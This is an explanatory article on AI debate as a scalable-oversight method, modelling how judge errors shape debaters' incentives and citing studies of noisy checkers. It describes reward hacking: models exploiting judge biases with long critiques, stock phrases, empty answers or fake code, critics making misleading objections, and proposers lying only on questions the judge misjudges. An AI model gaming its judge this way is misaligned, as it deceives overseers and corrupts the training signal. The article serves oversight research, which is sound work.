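# How judge errors change the incentives of AI debate

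## The debate game and the judge's place in it

AI debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two systems argue over a question, a judge names a winner, and training rewards that system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one response to what researchers now call scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to a system whose work is too advanced for its supervisors to evaluate unaided. Proponents hope that a person who could not answer a question alone can still judge an argument between two systems that can.

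*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. One system writes the code. The other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library is in use. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

### The 2018 proposal

Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge, who in the original proposal is a person, reads the whole exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

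Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. This goes on until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. A debate therefore follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments. That line is informative only because a strong opponent was looking for its weakest point. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game to the end.

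In many later versions, the debaters have different roles. A proposer gives an answer and a critic argues against it. Papers often keep the names Alice and Bob for these roles.

Debate in this sense is a way of training a system, and Irving and colleagues note that once training ends, the system can state its answer without debating. The judge's verdicts serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, so they shape how the system behaves after training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model judge votes eight times on each debate, and each debater's reward is its share of the votes. If six votes go to the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The only other terms in the reward are penalties for bad formatting and excess length, so whether the answer is right affects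 the reward only through the votes.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) suggests treating the judge as a parameter of the game, not as a third player. The judge has no payoff of its own but determines which arguments count, when the debate ends and what payoff each debater receives, so replacing the judge changes the game. For example, suppose a proposer's proof contains an algebra mistake. The critic wins by pointing it out if the judge can follow the algebra. If the judge can't, the same objection may gain the critic nothing, and the proposer has less reason to avoid such mistakes.

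### What the central claim asks of the judge

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues consider it an empirical question whether this is true in a particular setting. If it is, they hope that the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, that ordinary training methods can find this strategy and stay near it, and that the resulting systems are about as capable as systems trained without safety measures. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

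"Harder" here has to mean harder in front of a given judge. The scheme is attractive because the judge need not know the answer to the original question. But the judge must recognise a good refutation and let it override a first impression. The judge must also treat one exposed flaw as decisive, even if the same debater made other points that still sound convincing. Irving and colleagues suspect that people will find this unnatural, because speakers in competitive debates are penalised for leaving points unanswered.

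Their own theoretical analysis uses judges that are "limited but free of error". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, turns that idealisation into an explicit condition. It sets out the argument a developer would have to make to show that a debate-trained system is safe. One premise is that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach the judge. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues expect this to be among the hardest parts to establish. The central claim can also fail even with a perfect judge, when a debater builds an argument whose flaw neither side can find (the obfuscated arguments problem).

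### Best responses and equilibria

Whether a debater benefits from honesty depends on what the other debater does, and game theory has several ways to make this precise. Suppose Alice is defending a false theorem. Her proof has two lemmas, and she must hide the flaw in one of them. Bob has time to check only one lemma and wins if he finds the flaw.

A best response is the strategy that does best against a particular opponent strategy. If Alice always hides the flaw in the second lemma, Bob's best response is to check the second lemma.

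A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing alone. Fixed choices can't form an equilibrium here, because if Bob always checks the second lemma, Alice moves the flaw to the first. In equilibrium, both each pick one of the two lemmas at random with equal odds, and Bob wins half the time. Kovařík and Carey note that every Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives a given player the same expected payoff, which is called the value of the game.

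A dominant strategy is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the opponent does. If Bob has time to check both lemmas, checking both is dominant, so he no longer needs to guess Alice's habits.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first. The other, the follower, sees it and plays a best response, which the leader takes into account when choosing. Suppose Bob can again check only one lemma, but Alice must fix her plan in advance and Bob learns what it is. Alice may now also choose to defend a true theorem with a sound proof. This is her best choice, because Bob will catch any flaw she plans. But Bob has to know the plan to do this, since if he has prepared for flaws in the second lemma, he will miss one in the first.

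Two recent debate protocols differ in this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol has a Stackelberg guarantee, which means that for every dishonest proposer there is a critic who wins on average, but that critic can be constructed only once the proposer's strategy is fixed. For the same class of problems, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol in which honest play is dominant, in the sense that it wins with overwhelming probability against any opponent strategy.

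Their running example shows how a critic can catch a false claim without knowing the opponent's plan. Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and both sides agree that it is if a majority of the published papers support it. She says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so she has misreported at least one sixth of the whole literature. Bob picks a paper at random from the two thirds she counted in her favour. His chance of picking a misreported one is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, or one in four, whichever papers she misreported. Ten independent draws would catch her about 94% of the time. The one-in-four figure assumes that the judge judges the sampled paper correctly. Li and colleagues argue that training towards dominant strategies is much more stable than training towards Stackelberg equilibria.

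These terms describe a debater's general policy rather than its conduct in a single debate. According to Buhl and colleagues, training has reached equilibrium when neither debater can raise its expected payoff by adopting a different policy. An honest debater can therefore lose some debates to wrong verdicts and still have no reason to change. An honest equilibrium breaks down when some other policy could regularly exploit a judge's error.

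### Who or what the judge is

Theorists replace the human judge with a human oracle, a source that answers questions but whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it as a function from questions to yes or no, and the complexity results for debate concern what a protocol can settle with few such queries. Li and colleagues define it the same way. Their protocol relies on decomposition, which splits a claim into sub-claims whose truth settles it. At the bottom of the decomposition, the oracle's answer is correct by definition, so the judge cannot be mistaken in that model. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a looser definition in which the oracle returns a distribution over answers, because people vary. Such an oracle can be wrong occasionally, or nearly every time on a particular question.

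Training needs more verdicts than people have time to give. Irving and colleagues suggested training models to predict human verdicts, and Buhl and colleagues assume a simulated human judge throughout. Such a judge can err either because the people it simulates would be wrong or because it mispredicts their verdicts.

A model judge may be frozen or retrained. A frozen judge stays the same while the debaters train against it. Kenton and colleagues froze a small Gemini model and trained a stronger one against it, to imitate a developer who uses the previous generation of models to supervise the next. A frozen judge cannot learn from its mistakes, so a trick that works early in training keeps working.

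Retraining can correct a judge's mistakes only if it is known which verdicts were wrong. Irving and colleagues therefore kept the judge fixed in their small experiment on recognising handwritten digits, because training the judge and debaters together would assume access to the truth, which debate is supposed to do without. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a related game in which the judge, called the verifier, is a player with its own training loss. The verifier moves first, and a helpful prover and a sneaky prover respond. This works where correct solutions are known during training, but debate is meant for cases where they are not.

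### Two kinds of accuracy

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* to test whether the second debater helps. In consultancy, the judge talks to a single expert, who argues for the correct answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half. They meant it as a worst-case version of training on human approval, in which a system may learn to sound truthful without being so. In their experiment, people played all the roles, and the experts argued about stories that the judge had not read. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

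Those percentages measure judge accuracy, which is how often the verdict is right. Proposal accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is right, regardless of the verdict. Michael and colleagues assigned the sides, so their experiment could not test whether debate leads a system to choose better answers. Michael (2024) pointed out this gap a year later in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, saying that the results showed supervisors becoming more accurate, while the aim was to train models to be more accurate.

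The two can move in opposite directions. In the invented figures below, a proposer gets better at its task while the critic learns to persuade the judge to reject correct answers.

| Out of 100 questions | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's answer is correct | 60 | 80 |
| Correct answers the judge accepts | 54 | 40 |
| Wrong answers the judge rejects | 36 | 19 |
| Proposal accuracy | 60% | 80% |
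| Judge accuracy | 90% | 59% |

Late in training, the judge makes 40 false rejections among 80 correct answers and one false acceptance among 20 wrong answers. Despite the many false rejections, the proposer has good reason to be right, because a correct answer is ten times as likely to win as a wrong one.

Judge accuracy can also overstate a judge's skill. If a proposer is right on 75 questions out of 100, a judge that accepts every answer scores 75% without evaluating any of them. Kenton and colleagues therefore track the proposer's accuracy separately and grade the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both false acceptances and false rejections.

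### Ways a judge can go wrong

Judges err for different, overlapping reasons. Some see only part of the evidence, though they may reason well from what they see. Kovařík and Carey's model judge, for example, updates correctly on every fact it considers but can consider only a fixed number. Other errors are random noise, which varies each time the judge is asked, so repeating the question and averaging the answers removes it. Buhl and colleagues expect this noise to average out over the course of training.

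Systematic error recurs on the same questions or the same kinds of argument. Asking the judge again produces the same mistake, and a debater can learn to make arguments that trigger it. Kenton and colleagues found, for instance, that their judge was biased towards long critiques.

Prior belief is a common source of systematic error in people, who tend to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Irving and colleagues worried that if a debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, no rebuttal will change the judge's mind. Persuadability is nearly the opposite problem, where the judge changes the verdict too easily, for reasons such as confidence, emotion or who spoke last. Kovařík and Carey describe a judge so struck by each new argument that the last speaker always wins. They also mention bribes and threats, which can work even if the debater can't carry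 them out, as long as the judge believes them.

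## How judge errors enter the debaters' payoffs

When a judge errs, the reward goes to the wrong debater. This alone doesn't make lying worthwhile, because an error can make a liar lose the debate as easily as win it. A small model, made up for illustration, shows which errors change a debater's best strategy. In this model, each debater cares only about its chance of winning.

### Truth against a lie

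Suppose two debaters each choose whether to tell the truth or lie. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one tells the truth, that debater wins with probability *p*. The table gives a debater's chance of winning.

| | Opponent tells the truth | Opponent lies |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 1/2 | *p* |
| Lie | 1 - *p* | 1/2 |

Telling the truth instead of lying adds *p* - 1/2 to the chance of winning, whatever the opponent does. Telling the truth is therefore the dominant strategy if *p* is above 1/2, and lying is dominant if *p* is below 1/2. Kovařík and Carey simplify debates in a similar way, replacing the exchange of arguments with its value.

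If the judge also flips each verdict at random with probability *e*, a truthful debater can beat a liar in two ways: by winning on the arguments and avoiding a flip, or by losing on the arguments and getting one. The total probability is *p* × (1 - *e*) + (1 - *p*) × *e*, which exceeds 1/2 by (1 - 2*e*) × (*p* - 1/2). Random flips therefore multiply honesty's advantage by 1 - 2*e*, which shrinks it but doesn't reverse it while *e* is below 1/2. If liars usually persuade the judge, so that *p* is below 1/2, lying remains the better strategy, but by a smaller margin.

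Noise slows learning. With *p* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.3, honesty's advantage falls from 10 percentage points to 4. The number of debates a debater needs to detect an advantage is proportional to the inverse square of that advantage, so the debater needs 1/0.4², or about six times as many. The multiple is closer to twelve if truth always beats a lie under a noiseless judge, because noise then also makes the verdicts much more variable.

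Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, derive the same shrinkage for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR has no opposing debater, but an automatic checker, such as a set of unit tests, scores the model's answers and so sets its reward, as a judge does in debate. They trained a model to write short Python programs and sometimes inverted the test results for all of its answers to a problem. On average, the model's final score stayed within 1 percentage point of normal when they inverted up to 20% of the results, and within about 2 points at 30%, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses. At 40% the score fell substantially. The formula predicts that the model still learns at that level, but 25 times more slowly, which a training run of fixed length can't make up.

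Some models tolerate fewer reward errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors in RLVR. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test when rewards were flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76% when none were flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped.

### When a correct answer pays better

In a debate between a proposer and a critic, the proposer chooses between a correct answer and a wrong one. Let *a* be the probability that the judge accepts a wrong answer (false acceptance) and *b* the probability that the judge rejects a correct one (false rejection). A wrong answer wins with probability *a* and a correct one with probability 1 - *b*. The correct answer therefore has the higher expected payoff if 1 - *b* > *a*, or equivalently *a* + *b* < 1.

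Giving the correct answer may also carry a larger penalty, for example if it takes longer to find and training penalises length. If this extra penalty is *c*, in the same units as the reward, the correct answer has the higher payoff only if 1 - *a* - *b* exceeds *c*. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6, any extra penalty above 0.2 gives the wrong answer the higher payoff. A judge who is only slightly better than chance may therefore give debaters enough incentive to be right on easy questions but not on laborious ones.

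Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach the same condition for RLVR. They call 1 - *a* - *b* *J*, which is known in statistics as Youden's index. Their model tracks the share of wrong answers to a question as training makes better-rewarded answers more common. This share shrinks towards zero if *J* is positive, drifts if *J* is zero, and grows towards one if *J* is negative. The size of *J* affects the speed of learning but not its end point. When they trained a small model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose for positive *J* and fell for negative *J*.

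The theory assumes that the model sometimes produces a correct answer, since training can't reinforce one that never appears. It also treats the two kinds of error as interchangeable, though their effects differed slightly in the experiments. Gupta and Joshi point out that at *J* = 0.3, models trained with mostly false rejections scored 16.0 and those trained with mostly false acceptances scored 14.6, compared with 20.8 without noise.

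Judge accuracy depends heavily on how often the proposer is right, which doesn't appear in the condition. Suppose *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.6, and 90 out of 100 proposals are correct. The judge accepts 36 of the 90 correct answers and rejects 9 of the 10 wrong ones. That makes 45 right verdicts, fewer than the 50 expected from a coin toss. Yet the proposer has a strong reason to be right, because a correct answer wins 40% of the time and a wrong one only 10%. A judge who accepts everything (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) would be twice as accurate here but would give the proposer no reason to be right. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) saw proposers become more accurate even as critics exploited the judge with spurious objections.

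### Why a low average error rate is not enough

The condition has to hold separately for each kind of question a debater can distinguish. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.05 on 90% of questions, but *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6 on the rest. The averages are 0.125 for *a* and 0.105 for *b*, which add up to 0.23, so the condition holds on average. It fails on the difficult tenth, where a wrong answer wins 80% of the time and a correct one only 40%.

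| Proposer's policy | Chance of winning | Proposal accuracy | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer correctly | 89.5% | 100% | 89.5% |
| Answer wrongly only on the difficult tenth | 93.5% | 90% | 87.5% |
| Always answer wrongly | 12.5% | 0% | 87.5% |

A proposer should always answer correctly unless it can recognise the difficult tenth of questions, in which case it should lie only on those. A developer monitoring judge accuracy would then see it fall by only two points, and would see the same figure if every answer were wrong.

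Recognising such questions may not be hard. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and under 1% of correct answers to the easiest quarter, so a model that can estimate difficulty can partly predict the checker's errors. Experiments with random flips don't test for this danger. Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time a problem came up, and note that their controlled experiments don't cover persistent blind spots. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measures persistent gaps, identifying which tasks in a deployed set of unit tests let wrong programs through. Such gaps don't always cause harm. In one study of leaky tests that Gupta and Joshi review, they inflated the training reward by about 8 points but didn't affect accuracy on held-out problems.

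Errors can also depend on how an answer is written. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 - 993.538 + 740.756. Their checker had the right answers but, in some runs, also accepted any output containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", a model learned to begin with it, still did mostly correct arithmetic, and stopped improving too early. When it was "python", a model learned to write what looked like code and make up the result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker.

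The payoff model explains why learning stops in both cases. Once every output contains the word, the checker accepts everything, so *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and correct answers earn nothing extra. The payoffs don't explain why "python" did so much more damage. According to Egashira and colleagues, outputs containing "python" tended to be wrong from the start, so rewarding the word also taught the model to get sums wrong.

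In the same study, a checker with fewer errors did more harm. One version accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct result, while another accepted wrong answers on one side only. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training against it ended worse, probably because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

### Searching for a lie that works

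A debater can find a judge's errors by trying different arguments and seeing which ones succeed. Suppose 5% of lies fool a judge, and the errors are systematic, so a lie that works once always works. A debater that picks one lie at random succeeds 5% of the time. If it can test 20 independent lies first, the chance that at least one works is 1 - 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 45 lies, the chance is 90%.

The judge is no worse than before, but the proposer now faces a false acceptance rate of 0.64 instead of 0.05. If *b* is 0.4, *a* + *b* rises from 0.45 to 1.04, and lying becomes the better strategy.

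If the judge's errors are random, testing lies can't show a debater which ones are more likely to work. Suppose every lie has a fresh 5% chance of success each time the judge hears it. If the debater tests 20 lies, at least one will probably succeed, but its chance in the next debate is still 5%.

The 64% figure assumes that the lies succeed or fail independently. Twenty rewordings of the same false claim may all succeed or fail together, in which case testing them is little better than testing one. The debater also needs a copy of the judge or some other way to predict the verdict, unless training selects the arguments instead. Reinforcement learning samples many arguments and makes the winning ones more common, even if the debater never plans to deceive anyone.

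This search can find very crude errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a model judge that tended to accept answers consisting only of a stock opening phrase. After training against it, 94% of a model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another experiment they cover, only 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. Whether training finds an error can therefore depend on chance.

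Honest debaters can also search for evidence that a judge will recognise. Irving and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. Their judge saw only six pixels of each image, and with randomly chosen pixels it identified 59.4% of digits correctly. Its mistakes were scattered over many digits. They then had an honest debater and a liar take turns choosing pixels, each searching 10,000 simulated continuations before a move. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The lies that still succeeded were concentrated on two digits, with 5 often passing for 8 and 4 for 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so an honest debater couldn't point to an empty space where an 8 would have a line.

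Arcadia Alignment, a research group, applied selection only to the proposer. On ten coding problems, choosing the proposal that a judge rated highest out of up to 20 raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect.

### How both sides' play changes the error rates

The two error rates describe a judge facing particular debaters, so they change when the debaters do. The figures below, again invented, start with a judge that sees only the proposal. A critic then exposes three quarters of the wrong answers this judge would have accepted. Next, the critic learns to make misleading objections, which make the judge reject a third of the correct answers it would otherwise have accepted. Finally, the proposer learns to rebut half of these objections.

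| Debaters | *a* | *b* | 1 - *a* - *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer alone | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Critic exposes real flaws | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Critic also misleads the judge | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Proposer rebuts half the misleading objections | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

In a zero-sum game, the critic gains as much from getting a correct answer rejected as from catching a real mistake, so it has an incentive to make misleading objections. These objections can cancel the whole benefit of having a critic. The critic strengthens the incentive to be honest only if it lowers the judge's acceptance rate more for wrong answers than for correct ones.

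*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured this influence on programming problems and visual puzzles, with five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges. For three pairs, adding a critic cut false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points and left false rejections roughly unchanged, so the reward for being right grew by about the same amount. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. For the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its claims without checking them. In a sample of correct verdicts by one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, the judge had checked the answer in at least 67% of cases without a critic and at most 31% with one.

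Elasky and colleagues didn't train their critics to win, and the critics were free to agree with the proposer. Pressure to win makes false rejections more dangerous than they are in RLVR, because it rewards the critic for repeating whatever caused them. A model trained alone can learn to avoid the cause. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected every answer in English, *b* started close to 1 but soon fell, because one model switched to Chinese and another found a way to confuse the language detector.

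Kenton and colleagues saw this in early runs with no length limit on critiques. The critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every question. When a judge rejects nearly everything, *a* is close to 0 and *b* is close to 1, so there is almost no reward for being right. The team restored the balance by limiting critiques to 150 words.

Proposers also change the judge's error rates, even when nobody trains them to deceive, because a stronger model's mistakes are often harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker without an answer key accepted 32% of a weaker model's incorrect answers and 83% of a stronger model's. If that checker also rejected more than 17% of the stronger model's correct answers, it would accept incorrect answers more often than correct ones, and the model would have no incentive to be right. A developer who measures a judge's errors before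 training therefore has to measure them again as the debaters improve.

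## Judges who see only part of the evidence

A judge that correctly weighs every argument it hears can still reach the wrong verdict if it runs out of time before hearing everything that matters. The debaters usually know what the judge hasn't heard. Kovařík and Carey built a model to work out when debaters facing such a judge still have reason to answer truthfully.

### The debate game

The model formalises the 2018 game. The state of the world is random, and both debaters see it before answering simultaneously. After the arguments, the judge can check one fact itself, then sets the payoffs and adopts the answer of the debater who did better. The debate's error is the distance between that answer and the truth.

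Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if this error is zero in every possible world whenever both debaters play equilibrium strategies, and ε-truth-promoting if the error never exceeds ε under the same conditions. They also define a weaker version that limits only the average error. All three definitions concern the answers that debaters choose to give, so they are closer to proposal accuracy than to judge accuracy.

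### Feature debate

Feature debate is a simple case of this game. The world is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question is the value of some function *f* of those features, also between 0 and 1. Each argument reveals one feature. Debaters don't lie about features, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. Each debater makes *N* arguments, so the judge sees 2*N* features.

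The judge knows how likely each possible world is. Its final belief is the posterior mean, which is the average of *f* over all worlds that match what it has seen:

belief = E[ *f* | revealed features ]

A debater's payoff is the distance between its opponent's answer and this belief, minus the distance between its own answer and the belief. If the belief is 0.7 and the debaters answer 0.6 and 0.2, the first gets 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4 and the second gets -0.4.

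The debater with the higher answer therefore tries to raise the belief, and the other tries to lower it. Suppose each makes one argument, the first speaker revealing feature *i* and the second feature *j*. The belief then ends at one of two values:

*L* = max over *i* of min over *j* of the belief (the first speaker pushes up, the second down)

*U* = min over *i* of max over *j* of the belief (the first speaker pushes down, the second up)

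With more rounds, max and min alternate 2*N* times. *U* is never below *L*, because the last speaker can react to everything said before.

Kovařík and Carey prove that if a coin toss decides who speaks first, the best answers are exactly those from *L* to *U*. The judge's belief ends at *L* in one speaking order and at *U* in the other, so the average penalty for an answer *a* is half of |*a* - *L*| + |*a* - *U*|. This penalty is the same for every answer between *L* and *U* and larger for any answer outside. The calculation doesn't use the truth, so debaters answer truthfully only if the truth lies in the interval, and they are sure to do so only if *L* and *U* both equal it.

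If the answer depends on at most *N* features, either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, whatever the other does. The judge's belief must then end at the true value, so *L* and *U* both equal that value and any other answer loses.

### Too few rounds

One more feature can ruin the debate. Suppose the question is whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s (answer 1) or an even number (answer 0). The judge considers each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. The bits are 1, 0 and 1, so the true answer is 0. Each debater has two arguments.

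An honest debater answers 0 and reveals the first two bits. The third bit is equally likely to make the total odd or even, so the judge's belief is 1/2. The opponent has answered 1/2 and uses both its arguments on irrelevant features. The honest debater's answer is 1/2 away from the judge's belief and the opponent's matches it, so the honest debater loses by 1/2. Both debaters therefore answer 1/2 in equilibrium. The judge had room for four features and needed only three, but the opponent benefits from the judge's doubt and so won't reveal the last bit. With a third argument, the honest debater could have revealed that bit and won by 1/2.

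This judge knows that it is unsure, but Kovařík and Carey show that a similar question can make a judge swing between confident answers. Suppose eleven bits are all 1, but the judge thinks each has only a 1% chance of being 1. Before the debate, the judge gives a 10% probability to an odd number of 1s. Revealing one bit raises this to 91%, because the judge expects no more 1s, and revealing a second lowers it to 8%. If each debater has one argument, *L* is 0.10 and *U* is 0.91, so any answer in between is optimal, and the last speaker can persuade the judge. The true answer is 1, which is outside the interval.

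Other questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a claim is true exactly when ten bits are all 1. They are all 1, but the judge again thinks each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With four arguments, an honest debater can show four of the bits. The other six remain unknown, so the judge believes the claim with probability 1/64, which is therefore the best answer to give. If any bit were 0, the other side could settle the question with one argument.

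A debater can also stall. In Kovařík and Carey's construction, one feature reveals an unlikely problem that would make the correct answer wrong, and another reveals an equally unlikely fix. The two cancel out, so neither affects the judge's belief at the start. But if the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the honest one has to use an argument to reveal the fix. If there are many such problems, or if each takes several arguments to explain away, the honest debater may run out of arguments before making its main case.

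Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the speaking order matters, as a warning sign for failures of this kind. If both answers lie between *L* and *U*, the second speaker gains the distance between the two answers. The worst-case error is at least half the distance from *L* to *U*, so a large advantage for the second speaker means that the debate can produce a large error. A small advantage doesn't rule out a large error, though. In the three-bit example, *L* and *U* are both 1/2 and the order makes no difference, but the answer is still wrong by 1/2.

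The judge in these examples treats the facts as if nobody had selected them. A shrewder judge would do better on the ten-bit question by reasoning that the debater who denies the claim would have shown a 0 if there were one, so all ten bits are probably 1. Economists have long studied this kind of inference. Milgrom and Roberts found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a strategically sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need competing advisers, but competition is not generally enough for one who is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

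### Evidence that adds up

Speaking order stops mattering when each argument is separate evidence, as when a buyer weighs the pros and cons of a car. Kovařík and Carey measure such arguments in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. If the arguments are statistically independent given the answer, their effects on the log-odds add up. Each side uses its strongest arguments, *L* and *U* coincide, and there is one best answer:

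final log-odds = starting log-odds + the *N* strongest arguments for - the *N* strongest arguments against

The judge's error depends on the evidence each side has not presented. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, and ten facts support a claim with strength 1 each while two oppose it with strength 3 each. Together they give log-odds of 10 - 6 = 4, or a probability of 98%. If each debater can make only two arguments, the judge reaches 2 - 6 = -4, or 2%, and both debaters do best by answering 2%. With up to six arguments each, the judge would reach 50%, and with up to ten, the correct 98%. A short debate therefore favours a side with a few strong arguments over one with many weak ones.

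If debaters present their strongest arguments first, the judge can sometimes stop early. A debater's remaining arguments are no stronger than its latest one, which limits how far they could still move the judge's belief. Once the remaining arguments can't move that belief past the midpoint between the two answers, the winner is certain.

Kovařík and Carey also consider judges who learn a feature one binary digit at a time. If each feature can matter at most half as much as the one before it, the debaters can get close to the truth without revealing everything. After 100 rounds the error is below a thousandth of *L*\*, where *L*\* is a limit on how much the answer can vary between worlds.

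### Larger claims that the judge can check

Feature debates are slow partly because every argument concerns a single feature. Kovařík and Carey expected debates to take less time if debaters could also make broader claims and had to stand by them. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues showed how much time this can save.

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about whether a million bits contain an odd number of 1s. In feature debate, one debater might have to reveal all million bits. Alice could instead write out a running tally, stating after each bit whether the count so far is odd or even. If her final answer is wrong, the tally must contain a wrong step, and Bob names its position. The judge reads that position (about 20 bits), then checks Alice's entry there against her previous entry and one bit of the input. More generally, if the answer can be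 computed in *s* elementary steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge checks without error. The second assumption matters more here than in feature debate with independent evidence, because the whole verdict in Alice and Bob's debate depends on one entry. In that kind of feature debate, one misread argument may barely change the judge's opinion.

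### Claims that the judge can't check

So far, the judge has been able to check what the debaters say. A debater can show that a bit is 1 only if it is 1, so which arguments a debater can make depends on what is true. But a debater can call a proof "fundamentally flawed" whether or not it is.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, analysed debates made up entirely of such claims. Two debaters argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. The judge starts with each debater's initial answer and reasoning, and would be wrong with probability *R* if it decided on those alone. Chen and colleagues prove that the lowest error rate the judge can guarantee after a competitive debate is also *R*.

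The proof has two parts. The judge can guarantee an error rate no higher than *R*, because it can always ignore the debate. It can't guarantee a lower one, because the debaters may play an equilibrium in which their messages don't depend on which answer is right. For example, a judge that starts out 70% confident in an answer learns nothing from debaters who would say the same things whether or not that answer is right, so it is still wrong 30% of the time.

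Game theorists call messages cheap talk when sending them has no direct effect on payoffs and the receiver can't check them. Work on cheap talk includes a 1982 model by Crawford and Sobel. A babbling equilibrium is one in which the messages carry no information. Babbling can be an equilibrium here because the debaters care only about the verdict, which depends only on the judge's initial information and on messages the debaters could send in any world. They therefore face the same game whichever answer is right and have no reason to play it differently.

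Chen and colleagues call this a worst-case result. They note that other researchers have found competitive debate helpful, and suggest that those debaters reached a more informative equilibrium. But the paper's own assumptions rule out such an equilibrium when both debaters know the right answer. Every equilibrium of a zero-sum game has the same value, and the game is the same whichever answer is right, so a given verdict is equally likely either way. When debate between well-informed debaters does help, one of these assumptions has probably failed. For example, the judge may be able to check some claims, or false claims may be harder to defend convincingly than true ones.

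The theorem also assumes that the judge draws the best possible conclusions from what it hears and that no single message carries unlimited weight. Real judges can do worse than *R*, because they may believe messages they should ignore. Chen and colleagues saw this when they asked models to find errors in GPT-4's responses. They scored the results with F2, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives extra weight to catching errors. Alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.1. When the two debated competitively and GPT-4o-mini judged, the score was 24.9. The debaters often invented evidence or expressed too much confidence.

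Asking the same two models to add missing evidence and concede good points raised the score to 82.1, about the same as GPT-4o-mini alone. But these models were following instructions, not training to win. Chen and colleagues' theoretical version of cooperation rewards debaters for how much they reveal about the true answer, which a developer who doesn't know the answer can't easily measure. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies a different theoretical setting, where the debaters must learn how the judge decides. It found cases where cooperating debaters learn the right answers after a fixed number of mistakes, while opposing debaters never learn them.

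### Rules for choosing a winner

A judge that can check arguments but has time for only a few can still learn something from which arguments the debaters can produce, depending on the rule for choosing a winner. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, studied a small example with five facts, each supporting one of two sides. The side with at least three facts is right. The debaters know all five and can't lie, but the judge has time for only two arguments.

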